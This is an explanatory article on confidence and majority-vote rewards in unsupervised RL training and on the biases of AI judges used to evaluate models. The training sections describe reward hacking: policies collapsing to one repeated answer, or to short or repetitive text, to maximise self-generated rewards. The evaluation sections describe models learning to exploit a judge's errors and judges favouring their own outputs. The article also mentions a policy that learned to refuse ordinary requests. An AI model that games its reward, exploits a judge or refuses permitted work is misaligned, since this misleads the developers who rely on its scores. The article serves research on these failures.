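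Developers can calculate confidence rewards for any text, even if it has no final answer. The simplest is the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to its own response. Others reward low entropy, meaning that the model puts most of its probability on a few possible next tokens, or self-certainty, which measures how far the next-token probabilities are from uniform. However, a reply to the panicking user that the model rates as probable isn't necessarily reassuring.

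*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) contrasts these rewards, which depend only on how confident the model is, with external checks. A test suite runs a program and reports whether it passes, and a proof checker accepts only valid proofs. A faulty program can pass an incomplete test suite, but the result doesn't depend on the model's confidence.

### What repetition does to one problem

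Suppose the reward is the log-probability of an answer, and each round of training starts from the policy that the last round produced. RLHF's exact solution multiplies each answer's current probability p by exp(log p / τ), so

new probability ∝ p^(1 + 1/τ)

With τ = 1, each round squares every probability and then rescales the results to add up to 1. The table shows how the probabilities change on a problem where one wrong answer starts out slightly more probable than the correct one.

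| Round | Correct answer | Leading wrong answer | Another wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.400 | 0.450 | 0.150 |
| 1 | 0.416 | 0.526 | 0.058 |
| 2 | 0.381 | 0.611 | 0.008 |
| 3 | 0.280 | 0.719 | 0.000 |
| 4 | 0.132 | 0.868 | 0.000 |
| 5 | 0.023 | 0.977 | 0.000 |

The correct answer gains probability at first, because squaring nearly eliminates the least likely answer and the other two share its probability. After that, the correct answer can only lose probability to the leader. If it had started at 0.450 and its main rival at 0.400, the same numbers would apply with the first two columns swapped, and the correct answer would reach 0.977. Researchers call this process sharpening, and it raises the probability of whichever answer is ahead without ever changing the answers' order.

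Sharpening alone can make average accuracy rise and then fall. If 60% of a test's problems follow the pattern in the table and the other 40% follow its mirror image, average accuracy starts at 42%, rises to 47% after two rounds and then falls towards 40%, the share of problems on which the correct answer started ahead.

An agreement reward has a similar effect. Each round multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/τ), so with τ = 1 the probability of the leading wrong answer would rise from 0.45 to 0.69 in one round, and that of the correct answer would fall from 0.40 to 0.23. With only a few samples, the correct answer would sometimes win the vote by chance. He and colleagues prove that a policy trained this way converges on the answer that had the majority at the start. Their proof assumes that the majority answer never changes, which excludes the possibility of training correcting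 a wrong majority.

They also tested sharpening by training Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small model, separately on each of 25 maths problems with an entropy-based reward. On 22 of them, the model became more confident, but whether its top answer was correct did not change. Of the other three, two went from wrong to correct and one from correct to wrong.

### A guarantee of confidence

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* proves guarantees for repeated training on the log-probability reward. It measures the starting model with a condition number, κ₀, which is the average over prompts of

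1 / (probability of the model's most likely response)

A model that gives its top response a probability of 0.45 on every prompt has a condition number of about 2.2. Long responses produce much larger values. If the most likely response has 100 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, the whole response has a probability of about 0.00003, and the condition number is about 38,000.

A single round can fail when this number is large. The paper counts a failure when the new model's most likely response to a prompt has a probability of one half or less. Below that level, a model that always picks the most likely next token may miss its own most likely response. For any method there is a hard case in which the failure rate after one round is at least of the order of

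√(κ₀ × log(number of candidate policies) / n)

where n is the number of training examples. If κ₀ is as large as n, one round can't be relied on.

For T rounds with n new examples each, the paper bounds the share of prompts on which the top response has a probability of 1 − δ or less. Leaving out logarithmic factors, the bound is

1 / (γδ√n) × [1/√c + √κ₀ / (1 + √(nc))^((T − 1)/2)]

c is the lowest probability that any version of the model assigns to its top response on any prompt, and γ is the smallest gap in log-probability between the top response and the runner-up. If c and γ stay fixed, quadrupling the number of examples at least halves the bound. The term containing κ₀ shrinks exponentially with more rounds, and the paper concludes that repetition overcomes a poor starting model.

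That conclusion is stronger than the formula supports. The definition of c includes the starting model, so 1/c is at least κ₀, and the term that shrinks with extra rounds is never larger than the remaining term. Extra rounds can therefore reduce the bound by at most half, and a diffuse starting model still affects it through c.

The larger problem is that the paper defines the "optimal response" as the one to which the model gives the highest probability, whether or not it is correct. By the fifth round in the table, the model gives a wrong answer a probability of 0.977, which meets the guarantee for δ = 0.05. The theorem assumes that the developer can train the best policy under the objective, that c is above zero and that the top response has a clear lead. None of these assumptions requires the top response to be correct or to match human preference. The analysis also calls a starting model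 "poor" when it is unsure, regardless of whether it is mistaken.

The theorem also requires a KL weight τ no larger than about 1/√n. With 10,000 examples, τ would be around 0.01, and an exact round would raise each probability to the 101st power instead of squaring it. One such round would make the leading wrong answer in the table almost 150,000 times as likely as the correct one.

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* cites Yuan and colleagues' early gains as consistent with its theory, but Yuan and colleagues' model scored answers with a written rubric, which can rank a less probable answer above a more probable one. A developer would also need evidence that a model's most probable answers are usually correct before concluding that the log-probability reward makes the model more accurate.

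### Early gains and later collapse

That is often true in mathematics for models with enough mathematical training. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, with rewards based on agreement among 32 answers to each problem. They compared it with the same model trained on the correct answers, and tested both on competition problems not in the training data.

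With agreement rewards, the model's peak accuracy was about double its starting accuracy on all three training sets. On two of them, training with agreement rewards worked about as well as training on correct answers. On the third, a harder set of about 17,400 problems called DAPO, test accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while the model trained on correct answers kept improving.

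At the collapse, the agreement reward and the KL divergence from the starting model both jumped suddenly. Shafayat and colleagues read the outputs and found nearly random text followed by almost the same final answer for every problem. A policy that always gives the same answer always agrees with itself, so it earns the maximum reward.

Sharpening one problem at a time can't explain this, because it would preserve correct answers that were already the most likely. The single repeated answer may have been very unlikely on most problems at the start of training. It could spread because the same weights produce the answers to every problem, so the policy can learn one behavior that earns the reward on all of them.

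He and colleagues found the same early rise and later fall when they trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO. They varied the sampling temperature, batch size, KL penalty and number of answers per problem across five rewards, and performance eventually got worse in nearly every setting. Their most stable combination lasted about 1,000 steps.

The rewards failed in different ways. Multiplying the token probabilities gives short responses a higher reward, and the policy trained on that reward wrote responses that were too short. Averaging entropy over the tokens gives predictable text a higher reward, and the policies trained that way began repeating themselves. Majority voting and self-certainty deteriorated more slowly.

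The results also depend on the starting model. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, trained Qwen and Llama models on 1,024 problems with each kind of reward. Majority voting produced lasting gains only for a maths-specialised Qwen model, on mathematics and science. A general Qwen model improved on science at first, but collapsed after about 500 steps as its policy converged towards a single output. Self-certainty led to collapse in every setting they tested.

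They attribute the differences to what the models had learned before reinforcement learning, and tested this on Llama 3.2 3B. The standard instruction-tuned version gained nothing from majority voting. They then trained the base version further on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text and fine-tuned it on 43,500 solutions with the reasoning written out. After that, majority voting improved it substantially. Fine-tuning on the final solutions without the reasoning did not have this effect.

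### Preventing and predicting collapse

A small labelled set can help determine when to stop training. Shafayat and colleagues held back 1% of the DAPO dataset, about 170 problems with known answers, and stopped training when accuracy on those problems peaked. At that point, accuracy on the other test sets was also close to its best. This method needs far fewer labels than training on correct answers, but it still needs some answers from outside the model.

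Two other remedies worked without labels. The first took the majority answers from the starting model and kept them fixed during training, so the policy couldn't raise its reward by changing the vote. Training was more stable and reached about the same accuracy. The second trained only on the one-third of DAPO's problems with the largest majorities. This delayed the collapse beyond three passes through the data and gave results comparable to training on the whole set with correct answers.

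Small training sets also help prevent collapse. In 600-step runs on random subsets of DAPO, He and colleagues found that training stayed stable with 32 or 128 problems but collapsed with 512 or more. A likely reason is that the answers to a few repeated problems soon become unanimous. Every response then earns the same reward, so no response has an advantage over the others and training hardly changes the policy. The model trained on 32 problems had a KL divergence of only 0.057 from its starting point, about half that of the model trained on 512.

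This makes agreement rewards fairly safe for test-time training, in which a model trains on the very questions it has to answer. On 40 competition problems, the model's accuracy rose and then levelled off. But the votes can be wrong even when training is stable. In another run, He and colleagues trained the model on 32 problems for which its initial majority answer was wrong. Training strengthened nearly all those wrong answers, yet accuracy on other competition problems improved.

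He and colleagues also propose choosing models by how long they take to collapse, measured as the step at which the rewards' agreement with the correct answers falls below 1%. Among seven models, those that took longer to collapse under majority voting also gained more from training on correct answers. With the fastest settings, the test used less than a fifth as many tokens as full training runs. They say the test needs no correct answers, but it does, because their measure compares the rewards with the correct answers.

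### Why wrong votes can still help

Training that only sharpened a model's answers to each problem separately could not make the model more accurate than its initial majority vote. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) cites an earlier experiment in which a model exceeded this limit. The accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's majority answer on a set of maths problems rose from 66.4% to 85.2% after training on agreement rewards. Its single answers also became more accurate, on average, than the original majority vote.

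Their explanation is that each training step combines gradients from a batch of problems. In their measurements with batches of 64 to 128, a problem's own gradient accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem. A wrong vote therefore has little effect on its own problem. Wrong votes matter only if many of them push the weights in the same direction.

Errors in unrelated directions mostly cancel. Their total grows like √B with the batch size B, while the useful part of the gradients, which shares a direction, eventually grows like B. Suppose a share ε of the votes is wrong and each error is about as large as a normal gradient. The size of the sideways error relative to the correct update is then R, where

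R² = ε × (1 + (εB − 1)ρₑ) / (1 + (B − 1)ρ)

ρ is the average cosine between the correct gradients of two problems, and ρₑ is the same for the errors. A cosine of 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions.

With ε = 40% and ρ = 0.02, unrelated errors turn the update about 14 degrees off course in a batch of 256, and less than 3 degrees in a batch of 10,000. If the errors are as aligned with one another as the correct gradients are, the update is still about 22 degrees off in a batch of 10,000. These two cases correspond to random and systematic errors in an AI rater.

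Wilson and colleagues measured these directions on five Qwen and Llama models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. The gold standard was a rule that compares each final answer with a reference answer. The next table shows the estimated cosine between each reward's average update and the gold standard's average update, for Qwen3-1.7B-Base before training. Sampling error can push the estimate slightly above 1.

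| Reward | Responses scored wrongly | Cosine with gold update |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 1.00 |
| Gold labels, some flipped at random | 20.4% | 1.01 |
| Gold labels, some flipped by length | 20.4% | 0.29 |
| Gold labels, more flipped by length | 31.4% | −0.13 |
| Trained reward model | not applicable | 0.98 |
| Self-certainty | not applicable | 0.90 |
| Response length | not applicable | −0.42 |

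Flipping labels by length, which marked the longest correct responses as wrong and the shortest incorrect ones as right, nearly destroyed the direction, while random flips at the same error rate did not harm it. The cosine for majority voting was within error of 1 on all five models. The cosine for self-certainty was below 1 because self-certainty favours the same kind of response on every problem.

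They also trained Qwen3-4B-Base twice on the same problems, once with majority votes and once with reference answers. In the first batch, the majority answer was wrong on 76 of the problems they analysed. The majority-vote update was still expected to improve accuracy on 82% of those 76, because the other problems in the batch outweighed the effect of the wrong vote.

Some of this improvement carried over to new problems. The starting model's majority answer was wrong on 66 difficult test problems. After 20 steps of majority-vote training, it was right on 13 of them, or 20%, compared with about 7% expected from resampling alone. Of the 68 majority answers that were right at the start, only 3 became wrong. So training can correct the majority answer, contrary to the assumption in He and colleagues' proof.

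Training on reference answers still improved the model more. On a broader test of 500 problems, 20 steps of majority-vote training raised the accuracy of single answers by 24 points, almost as much as the 26 points from reference answers. But it raised the accuracy of the majority answer among 64 samples by only about 3 points, compared with 10 for reference answers. Most of the gain from majority-vote training came from making single answers more like the existing majority, as sharpening predicts.

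The measurements also leave out problems that the model gets wrong on every attempt. These problems have no gold gradient to compare with, but they can still have a majority answer. Including them barely changed the average direction but increased R in the first batch from 0.43 to 0.75. In an actual training run, they add a lot of noise.

### Conditions under which both results hold

The two sets of results cover different stages of training. Wilson and colleagues compared their models after 20 steps of 256 problems each, about 5,000 in all. Shafayat and colleagues' runs on DAPO peaked after 6,400 to 9,600 problems. The models and settings differ, so the counts are only roughly comparable, but both groups found gains early in training. Wilson and colleagues report that entropy rose sharply in their majority-vote run after step 15, and they did not study what followed. Over nine steps they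 tracked closely, errors were already accumulating slightly faster than unrelated errors would.

Collapse to a single answer also fits their explanation. A policy that gives the same answer to every problem makes an error shared across the whole batch, so larger batches can't cancel it. Majority voting seems to work while wrong votes are specific to each problem, and to stop working once the policy finds a shortcut that works on every problem.

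However, a model can fail to improve even when its first update points in nearly the right direction. For the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 3B, Wilson and colleagues estimated a cosine of 0.997 between the majority-vote and gold updates, but Rahman and colleagues found that the same model gained nothing from majority voting. They also replaced some of the correct answers used in training with each model's most common wrong answer. Qwen models kept their gains on mathematics and science with up to 70% of the answers replaced, while the Llama models got worse once half were wrong. How much a model benefits seems to depend on what it already knows about the subject, which the direction of the first update doesn't measure.

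The evidence on fixed labels is mixed. They stabilised training for Shafayat and colleagues. But at step 20 of Wilson and colleagues' run, labels from the starting model delivered 63% of the useful part of the gold update, compared with 98% for votes from the current policy. Fixed labels prevent the policy from influencing its own reward, but they may slow learning. A developer who has the correct answers to a few hundred questions could instead use votes from the current policy and stop training when accuracy on those questions falls.

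None of these experiments used human preferences as the gold standard, so their findings may not carry over to tasks judged by human preference. Wrong answers to different maths problems have little in common, but a habit such as padding or flattery can appear in a model's replies to almost every prompt. If a confidence reward favours that habit, its errors push the model in the same direction each time, and using more prompts or larger batches will not remove them.

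## Evaluating models with AI judges

After training, a developer must check whether the model has improved. For tasks without an answer key, AI judges now do much of this checking. For example, they produced most of the win rates quoted for self-rewarding training. An error in the judge affects more than one model, because other developers use the published results to choose models and training methods.

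### From verdicts to scores

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes the main formats for AI judging, which resemble those used to produce AI feedback. When a judge compares pairs of answers, a model's win rate is the share of comparisons it wins. Comparing every model with every other takes 45 pairings for 10 models and 4,950 for 100, so benchmarks such as AlpacaEval 2.0 (805 prompts) and Arena-Hard (500 prompts) compare each model with a fixed baseline instead.

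The judge can also score one answer at a time, with or without a rubric. MT-Bench has 80 two-part questions, and a model's result is the average of its 160 scores out of 10. Scoring single answers takes fewer calls to the judge than comparing pairs, but the scores may not show small differences between models and may shift when the judge model changes.

Some leaderboards rank models by the verdicts of AI judges. Chatbot Arena, now called LMArena, uses human votes instead. Visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. Researchers often check how well AI judges agree with those votes.

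### How often judges agree with people

A measurement by Zheng and colleagues made AI judges widely accepted. Six models answered the MT-Bench questions, and 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared the answers. The researchers calculated how often GPT-4 agreed with a randomly chosen person and how often two people agreed with each other. These are the figures for the first part of each question.

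| | GPT-4 and a person | Two people | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ties excluded | 85% | 81% | 50% |
| Ties included | 66% | 63% | 33% |

The widely cited 85% figure excludes the 36% of votes in which either the person or GPT-4 called a tie, or GPT-4's choice changed when the answers swapped places. When people disagreed with GPT-4, the researchers showed them its explanation. People called it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their choice in 34%. The explanations may have contained points people had missed, or they may just have been persuasive.

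Agreement also rose with the gap between the models being compared, from about 70% for models with similar win rates to close to 100% for models with very different ones. An average over many models therefore overstates how well a judge will do at a developer's usual task, which is comparing two versions of the same model.

Later figures vary widely with the task. *JudgeBench* (2024) tests whether a judge can pick the objectively correct answer from a pair. A judge based on GPT-4o did so for 57% of pairs overall, and for 51% to 75% depending on the category. Judging is much easier when the judge is given the correct answer to a maths problem, and in that setting some of the small judges that Lyu and colleagues tested in 2026 matched a rule-based checker about 98% of the time.

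There is less evidence from expert raters. tianpan.co's *The LLM-Judge Ceiling* (2026) reports 64–68% agreement between AI judges and people in dietetics, mental health and legal reasoning, well below agreement among experts. These figures come from a blog's summary of several studies, so they are only a rough guide. *EuroExec* (2026), which used expert evaluators for business decisions, tested one frontier model as a judge and found the biases that earlier research had described.

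An AI judge may give different verdicts on the same pair of answers when run more than once. In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026), the judge's chance of preferring a given answer was between 20% and 80% for 43% of pairs. If that chance is 70%, two runs on the same pair would give the same verdict only 58% of the time. A benchmark that runs the judge once per pair hides this variation.

### Position and length

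To measure position bias, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each question twice, which gave pairs of very similar answers. They then showed the judges each pair in both orders. GPT-4 gave consistent verdicts on 65% of pairs, GPT-3.5 on 46% and Claude-v1 on 24%. Most of the inconsistent verdicts favoured whichever answer came first. Adding three worked examples to the prompt raised GPT-4's consistency to 77.5%, but made each call four times as expensive.

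These pairs were deliberately hard to tell apart, but order also mattered on ordinary pairs of news summaries. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) found that swapping the order reversed GPT-4's preference 25% of the time, GPT-3.5's 58% and Llama 2's 89%. Treating such reversals as ties removes the advantage of coming first but leaves many comparisons undecided.

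To test whether AI judges favor longer answers, Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained a numbered list and put a reworded copy of the list before the original, which made the answers longer without adding information. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each preferred the padded version in 21 of the 23 cases, while GPT-4 did so in 2. Newer benchmarks such as AlpacaEval 2.0 adjust for length, but this doesn't correct for headings, lists or a confident tone, which can also make a judge favor an answer.

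### Judges and their own writing

Zheng and colleagues also compared the win rates each AI judge gave with those from human votes. GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10% higher than people did, and Claude-v1 gave itself one 25% higher. GPT-3.5 did not favour itself, and the judges also favoured some other models. Because the data were limited, the researchers could not tell whether the judges were biased towards their own answers.

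A strong model may prefer its own answers partly because they are better, but Panickssery and colleagues' results show that quality can't be the only reason. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarised 1,000 news articles from each of two datasets, and each model then compared its summaries with those of the other models and of human writers. If two models judged only by quality, and judged it correctly, the rates at which each preferred its own summaries to the other's would add up to 100%. For example, if GPT-4 preferred its own summaries to GPT-3.5's 70% of the time, GPT-3.5 would prefer its own 30% of the time. In the experiment, the sum was above 100% for every pair of models, so at least one model in each pair overrated its own summaries.

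AI judges may favour their own text because they recognise it. In one study, GPT-4 could pick out its own summary 73.5% of the time without fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on 500 articles, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 could do so more than 90% of the time, and the better a model recognised its summaries, the more strongly it preferred them.

Judges chose the fine-tuned models' summaries over the original models' only 46% of the time on average, which is evidence against the possibility that fine-tuning strengthened the preference by making the summaries better. In another test, the researchers showed the judges a label naming each summary's source, sometimes falsely. On one dataset, swapping the labels reversed GPT-4's and GPT-3.5's preferences, but on the other it had no clear effect. Recognition is therefore a plausible but unproven cause of self-preference. The experiment had no human ratings of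 the summaries, so it can't show how much of each model's preference was bias.

### Models trained on a judge's writing

Leaving the judge off a leaderboard doesn't solve the problem if other models on it were trained on the judge's answers. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested this with GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, which each answered the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of a small model on each set of answers, so the three "students" differed only in whose answers they had learned from. The three large models then judged the students against one another on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0.

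Their leakage score measures how much better a student does when its own teacher is the judge. For each student, they take the win rate its own teacher gives it, subtract the average of the win rates both teachers give it, and divide the result by that average. They then average the results for the two students. If GPT-4o and Gemini each gave their own student a 60% win rate and the other's student 40%, the score would be (60 − 50) / 50, or 20%.

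Students of GPT-4o and Gemini had average scores of 23.6% when the small model was Mistral 7B and 27.9% when it was Qwen2.5 14B. The highest score on a single benchmark, 37.1%, would correspond to one judge giving a student about 69% and the other giving it 31%. But students of GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 had scores close to zero. All the large scores involved Gemini, so the size of the effect depends heavily on the pair of judges.

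Leakage was weaker when the judge was more distantly related to the model that wrote the training answers. The next table gives the scores for Mistral students.

| Relation between the judge and the writer of the training answers | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Writer had itself learned from the judge's answers | 19.3–22.3% |
| Same family and series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo | 8.9% |
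| Same family, older series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 | 2.8% |

The judges could not reliably tell which answers came from their own students, so this bias doesn't depend on recognizing them. But a small classifier trained to identify which of the three students wrote an answer was right 82% of the time, so the students' writing did differ. When another model rewrote the answers to remove their style but keep their content, the score for the GPT-4o and Gemini pair fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. About half of the leakage in that test therefore came from style, and better content is unlikely to explain that half.

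The leakage score compares judges only with each other. To compare them with people, Li and colleagues collected human-labeled pairs of answers in which one answer came from a model trained on GPT-4-related text, such as Vicuna. GPT-4's rate of wrongly choosing the related model's answer was 17.8 percentage points higher than its rate of wrongly rejecting it. People had decided which answer was better, so the quality of the answers can't explain the gap.

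Leakage may have a modest effect on actual leaderboards. Three Vicuna models ranked on average 1.33 places higher on AlpacaEval 2.0, which used GPT-4 as the judge, than on LMArena. Three models are too few to separate the effect of leakage from other differences between the two leaderboards.

### Models that make the same mistakes

A judge may favour a model even if neither has learned from the other. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how far two models' mistakes overlap beyond what their accuracy would produce by chance:

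similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two models are each right on 80% of questions. If their errors were independent, both would be right on 64% and both wrong on 4%, for a total of 68%. If the actual total is 84%, the similarity is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or 0.5. Goel and colleagues' full measure also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for each model's confidence.

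Nine AI judges marked 39 models' written answers to 8,707 difficult questions as right or wrong, without seeing the correct answers. The multiple-choice version of the same questions provided an answer key for measuring accuracy and similarity. Qwen2.5 72B, one of the judges, marked 71% of Qwen2.5 7B's answers correct and 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's. By the answer key, Llama 3.1 70B was more accurate, at 51% compared with 41% for Qwen2.5 7B.

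Across all models, the correlation between similarity to the judge and the judge's score averaged 0.84, where 1 is perfect. Part of this reflects real quality, because accurate models tend to resemble accurate judges. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation fell to between 0.35 and 0.65 but remained statistically significant for all nine judges. A likely reason is that a judge that holds a false belief will mark the same false belief as correct. This is unproven, because nobody can yet make a model less similar to a judge without changing its abilities.

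Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. If this trend has continued, a judge from another company is a less independent check than it used to be.

### When the same judge trains and tests

*Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes how developers came to use the same kind of AI verdict to compare models, reward them in reinforcement learning and filter their training data. A developer can therefore easily use one judge, or two closely related ones, both to train a model and to test it. If the judge makes the same errors in training and testing, the model can learn to exploit them and score higher without getting better.

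Suppose a model competes with a fixed baseline on 1,000 prompts. Before training, it wins 500 according to people and 500 according to an AI judge. The judge favors answers that end with a confident summary, and people don't care about these summaries. Training on the judge's preferences makes the model add one every time. The judge now picks the model's answer on 100 of the 500 prompts where it used to pick the baseline's, so the model's win rate rises from 50% to 60% with the judge but stays at 50% with people.

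A developer could not detect the problem from the judge's results alone. The 95% margin of error on 1,000 prompts is about 3 points, so a 60% win rate looks far too high to be chance. A related judge with half the weakness would give 55%, which the developer might take as partial confirmation. If 200 people each judged one prompt, they would probably give a win rate near 50%, with a margin of about 7 points, which would be enough to cast serious doubt on the 60%.

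Real evaluations can be circular in less obvious ways. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) tested a judge of code quality on 54 directories of code. Human experts had scored 15 of them, and a model calibrated on those scores had labelled the other 39. The judge, the agents that wrote the code and every other model in the system came from one model family. The paper acknowledges that most of the reported agreement is therefore between the judge and another model.

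How much a judge's preferences carry over also depends on the training method. Li and colleagues found a leakage score of 23.6% when students copied a judge's answers and 5.2% when they were trained with DPO on its preference labels. This is reassuring for a single round of training on a fixed set of comparisons, but it is weak evidence about long reinforcement learning runs, in which a policy can keep searching for answers the judge overrates. For instance, the Llama policy that learned to refuse ordinary requests also did very well on a public benchmark with a different judge.

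### How many human labels a judge can replace

A small set of human labels can correct a judge's average error, using the same subtraction that corrects AI preference labels. The judge is worth using only if this takes fewer human labels than human evaluation alone. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that the saving is limited when the judge is no better than the model it evaluates.

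A judge that is weaker than the models it evaluates can rank the better model lower. Suppose a test has 100 questions with two possible answers each, and the judge, which answers 84 correctly, marks other models against its own answers. Model A gets those same 84 right plus 2 more, and model B gets them right plus 8 more. On the 16 questions the judge gets wrong, each correct answer loses a model a point, because the judge marks it correct only if it makes the same mistake. A therefore scores 84 + 14 = 98 and B scores 84 + 8 = 92, although A actually answered 86 questions correctly and B answered 92.

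A judge that agrees with the gold standard on 90% of answers can still overrate one model by 10 points and underrate another by 10. Without further information, its ranking is reliable only for models more than 20 points apart.

Correcting each model's score with human labels fixes the ranking, but the number of labels needed depends on the correlation ρ between the judge's verdicts and people's. With unlimited judge verdicts, the best unbiased correction makes n human labels as informative as

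n / (1 − ρ²)

Dorner and colleagues show that ρ² is at most one half when the judge's agreement with the gold standard is at least 50% but no higher than the evaluated model's own score. In that case, the judge can at best halve the number of human labels needed.

Intuitively, evaluating a strong model means counting a small number of mistakes. If the judge makes at least as many mistakes of its own, they hide the ones it is supposed to find. The table shows an example in which a model gives 900 correct answers out of 1,000. The last column shows how many human labels, combined with unlimited judge verdicts, are as informative as 1,000 human labels alone.

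| Judge's errors per 1,000 answers | Type of error | Agreement with people | Human labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Accepts every wrong answer | 90% | 1,000 |
| 100 | Half accept wrong answers, half reject correct ones | 90% | 802 |
| 100 | Rejects correct answers only | 90% | 556 |
| 50 | Half and half | 95% | 478 |
| 10 | Half and half | 99% | 108 |

The judge in the first row agrees with people 90% of the time but provides no information, because it accepts everything. The judge in the last row makes a tenth as many errors as the model and replaces almost nine-tenths of the human work.

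Win rates need a separate calculation, because a model may win only half its comparisons while the judge agrees with people on 80% of them, and the theorem doesn't cover that case. The formula still applies. If the judge's errors favour neither side, ρ is 0.6, and 640 human labels combined with the judge's verdicts give as precise an estimate as 1,000 human labels alone. To halve the number of human labels needed, the judge would have to agree with people slightly more than 85% of the time. In Zheng and colleagues' study, pairs of people agreed with each other less often than that, even with ties left out.

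Dorner and colleagues also estimated the largest possible saving on real benchmarks. With GPT-4 as judge on MT-Bench, the saving sometimes came close to half but never reached it. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, it was often much smaller. When judges gave right-or-wrong verdicts, the saving exceeded half for only one model, Llama 2 7B, which was far weaker than its judges. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its verdicts increased the saving in every case, but it stayed below half for frontier models.

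Judges can save more human labels when they make far fewer mistakes than the model they evaluate. This happens when a strong judge evaluates a cheap, weaker model, when developers have enough data to train a specialised judge, and when checking an answer is much easier than producing it. If the judge makes a fraction ε as many errors as the model, it can reduce the number of human labels needed by a factor of at most 2/ε. A judge that makes half as many errors as the model could at best cut the labels needed to a quarter.

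Developers can also make judging easier by changing how they set it up. When Zheng and colleagues simply asked GPT-4 to grade answers to maths problems, it accepted wrong answers in 14 of 20 tests. It could often solve these problems itself, but the answers it was grading misled it. When it first solved each problem separately and then graded against its own solution, it failed in only 3 tests.

### Checks that expose a false gain

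The most direct check is a set of human labels that weren't used to train the model or to choose the judge and its prompt. Li and colleagues compared several ways to reduce GPT-4's 17.8-point bias towards related models. Changing the prompt left the bias at 18.3 points, and paraphrasing the answers left it at 18.7. Asking the judge to reason first reduced it to 15.6. Only calibrating the judge's verdicts on a held-out set of examples reduced it substantially, to 7.3.

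Using judges from unrelated model families can reveal a preference that only one of them has. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024) proposes a panel of models from different families and compares its verdicts with human votes from Chatbot Arena. In the example with 1,000 prompts, a judge without the preference for summaries would have reported no gain, and the developer could have seen from the 10-point disagreement where to look. Agreement between judges is weaker evidence, because models from different companies can make the same mistake. A judge related to any model that wrote the training data isn't independent, so it helps to know which models those were, but many developers don't publish this.

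A corrected result should come with an interval that includes the uncertainty in the correction. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) says that most evaluation pipelines either treat the judge's output as correct or apply rough fixes, such as combining several prompts. With 400 human labels and a judge good enough to make them as informative as 600, the developer in the example would report a win rate of about 50%, give or take 4 points, instead of the uncorrected 60%, give or take 3.

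*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that comparing two models is more fragile than scoring one, because a correction for the judge's errors that works for one model may not work for the other. Suppose two models are both right 70% of the time, and the judge accepts 95% of their correct answers. It also accepts 20% of model A's wrong answers and 40% of model B's, which are in a style it favors. The raw scores are 72.5% for A and 78.5% for B. If the developer measures the judge's error rates on A and uses them to correct both scores, A gets 70% and B gets (78.5 − 20) / (95 − 20), or 78%, which widens the false gap between them from 6 points to 8.

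To avoid this, the developer needs human labels on each model's answers, and new labels whenever training changes the model substantially. This is hard to sustain with expert raters. *EuroExec* points out that a different group of experts would give different numbers, and that adding new models becomes impractical once the original experts are unavailable.
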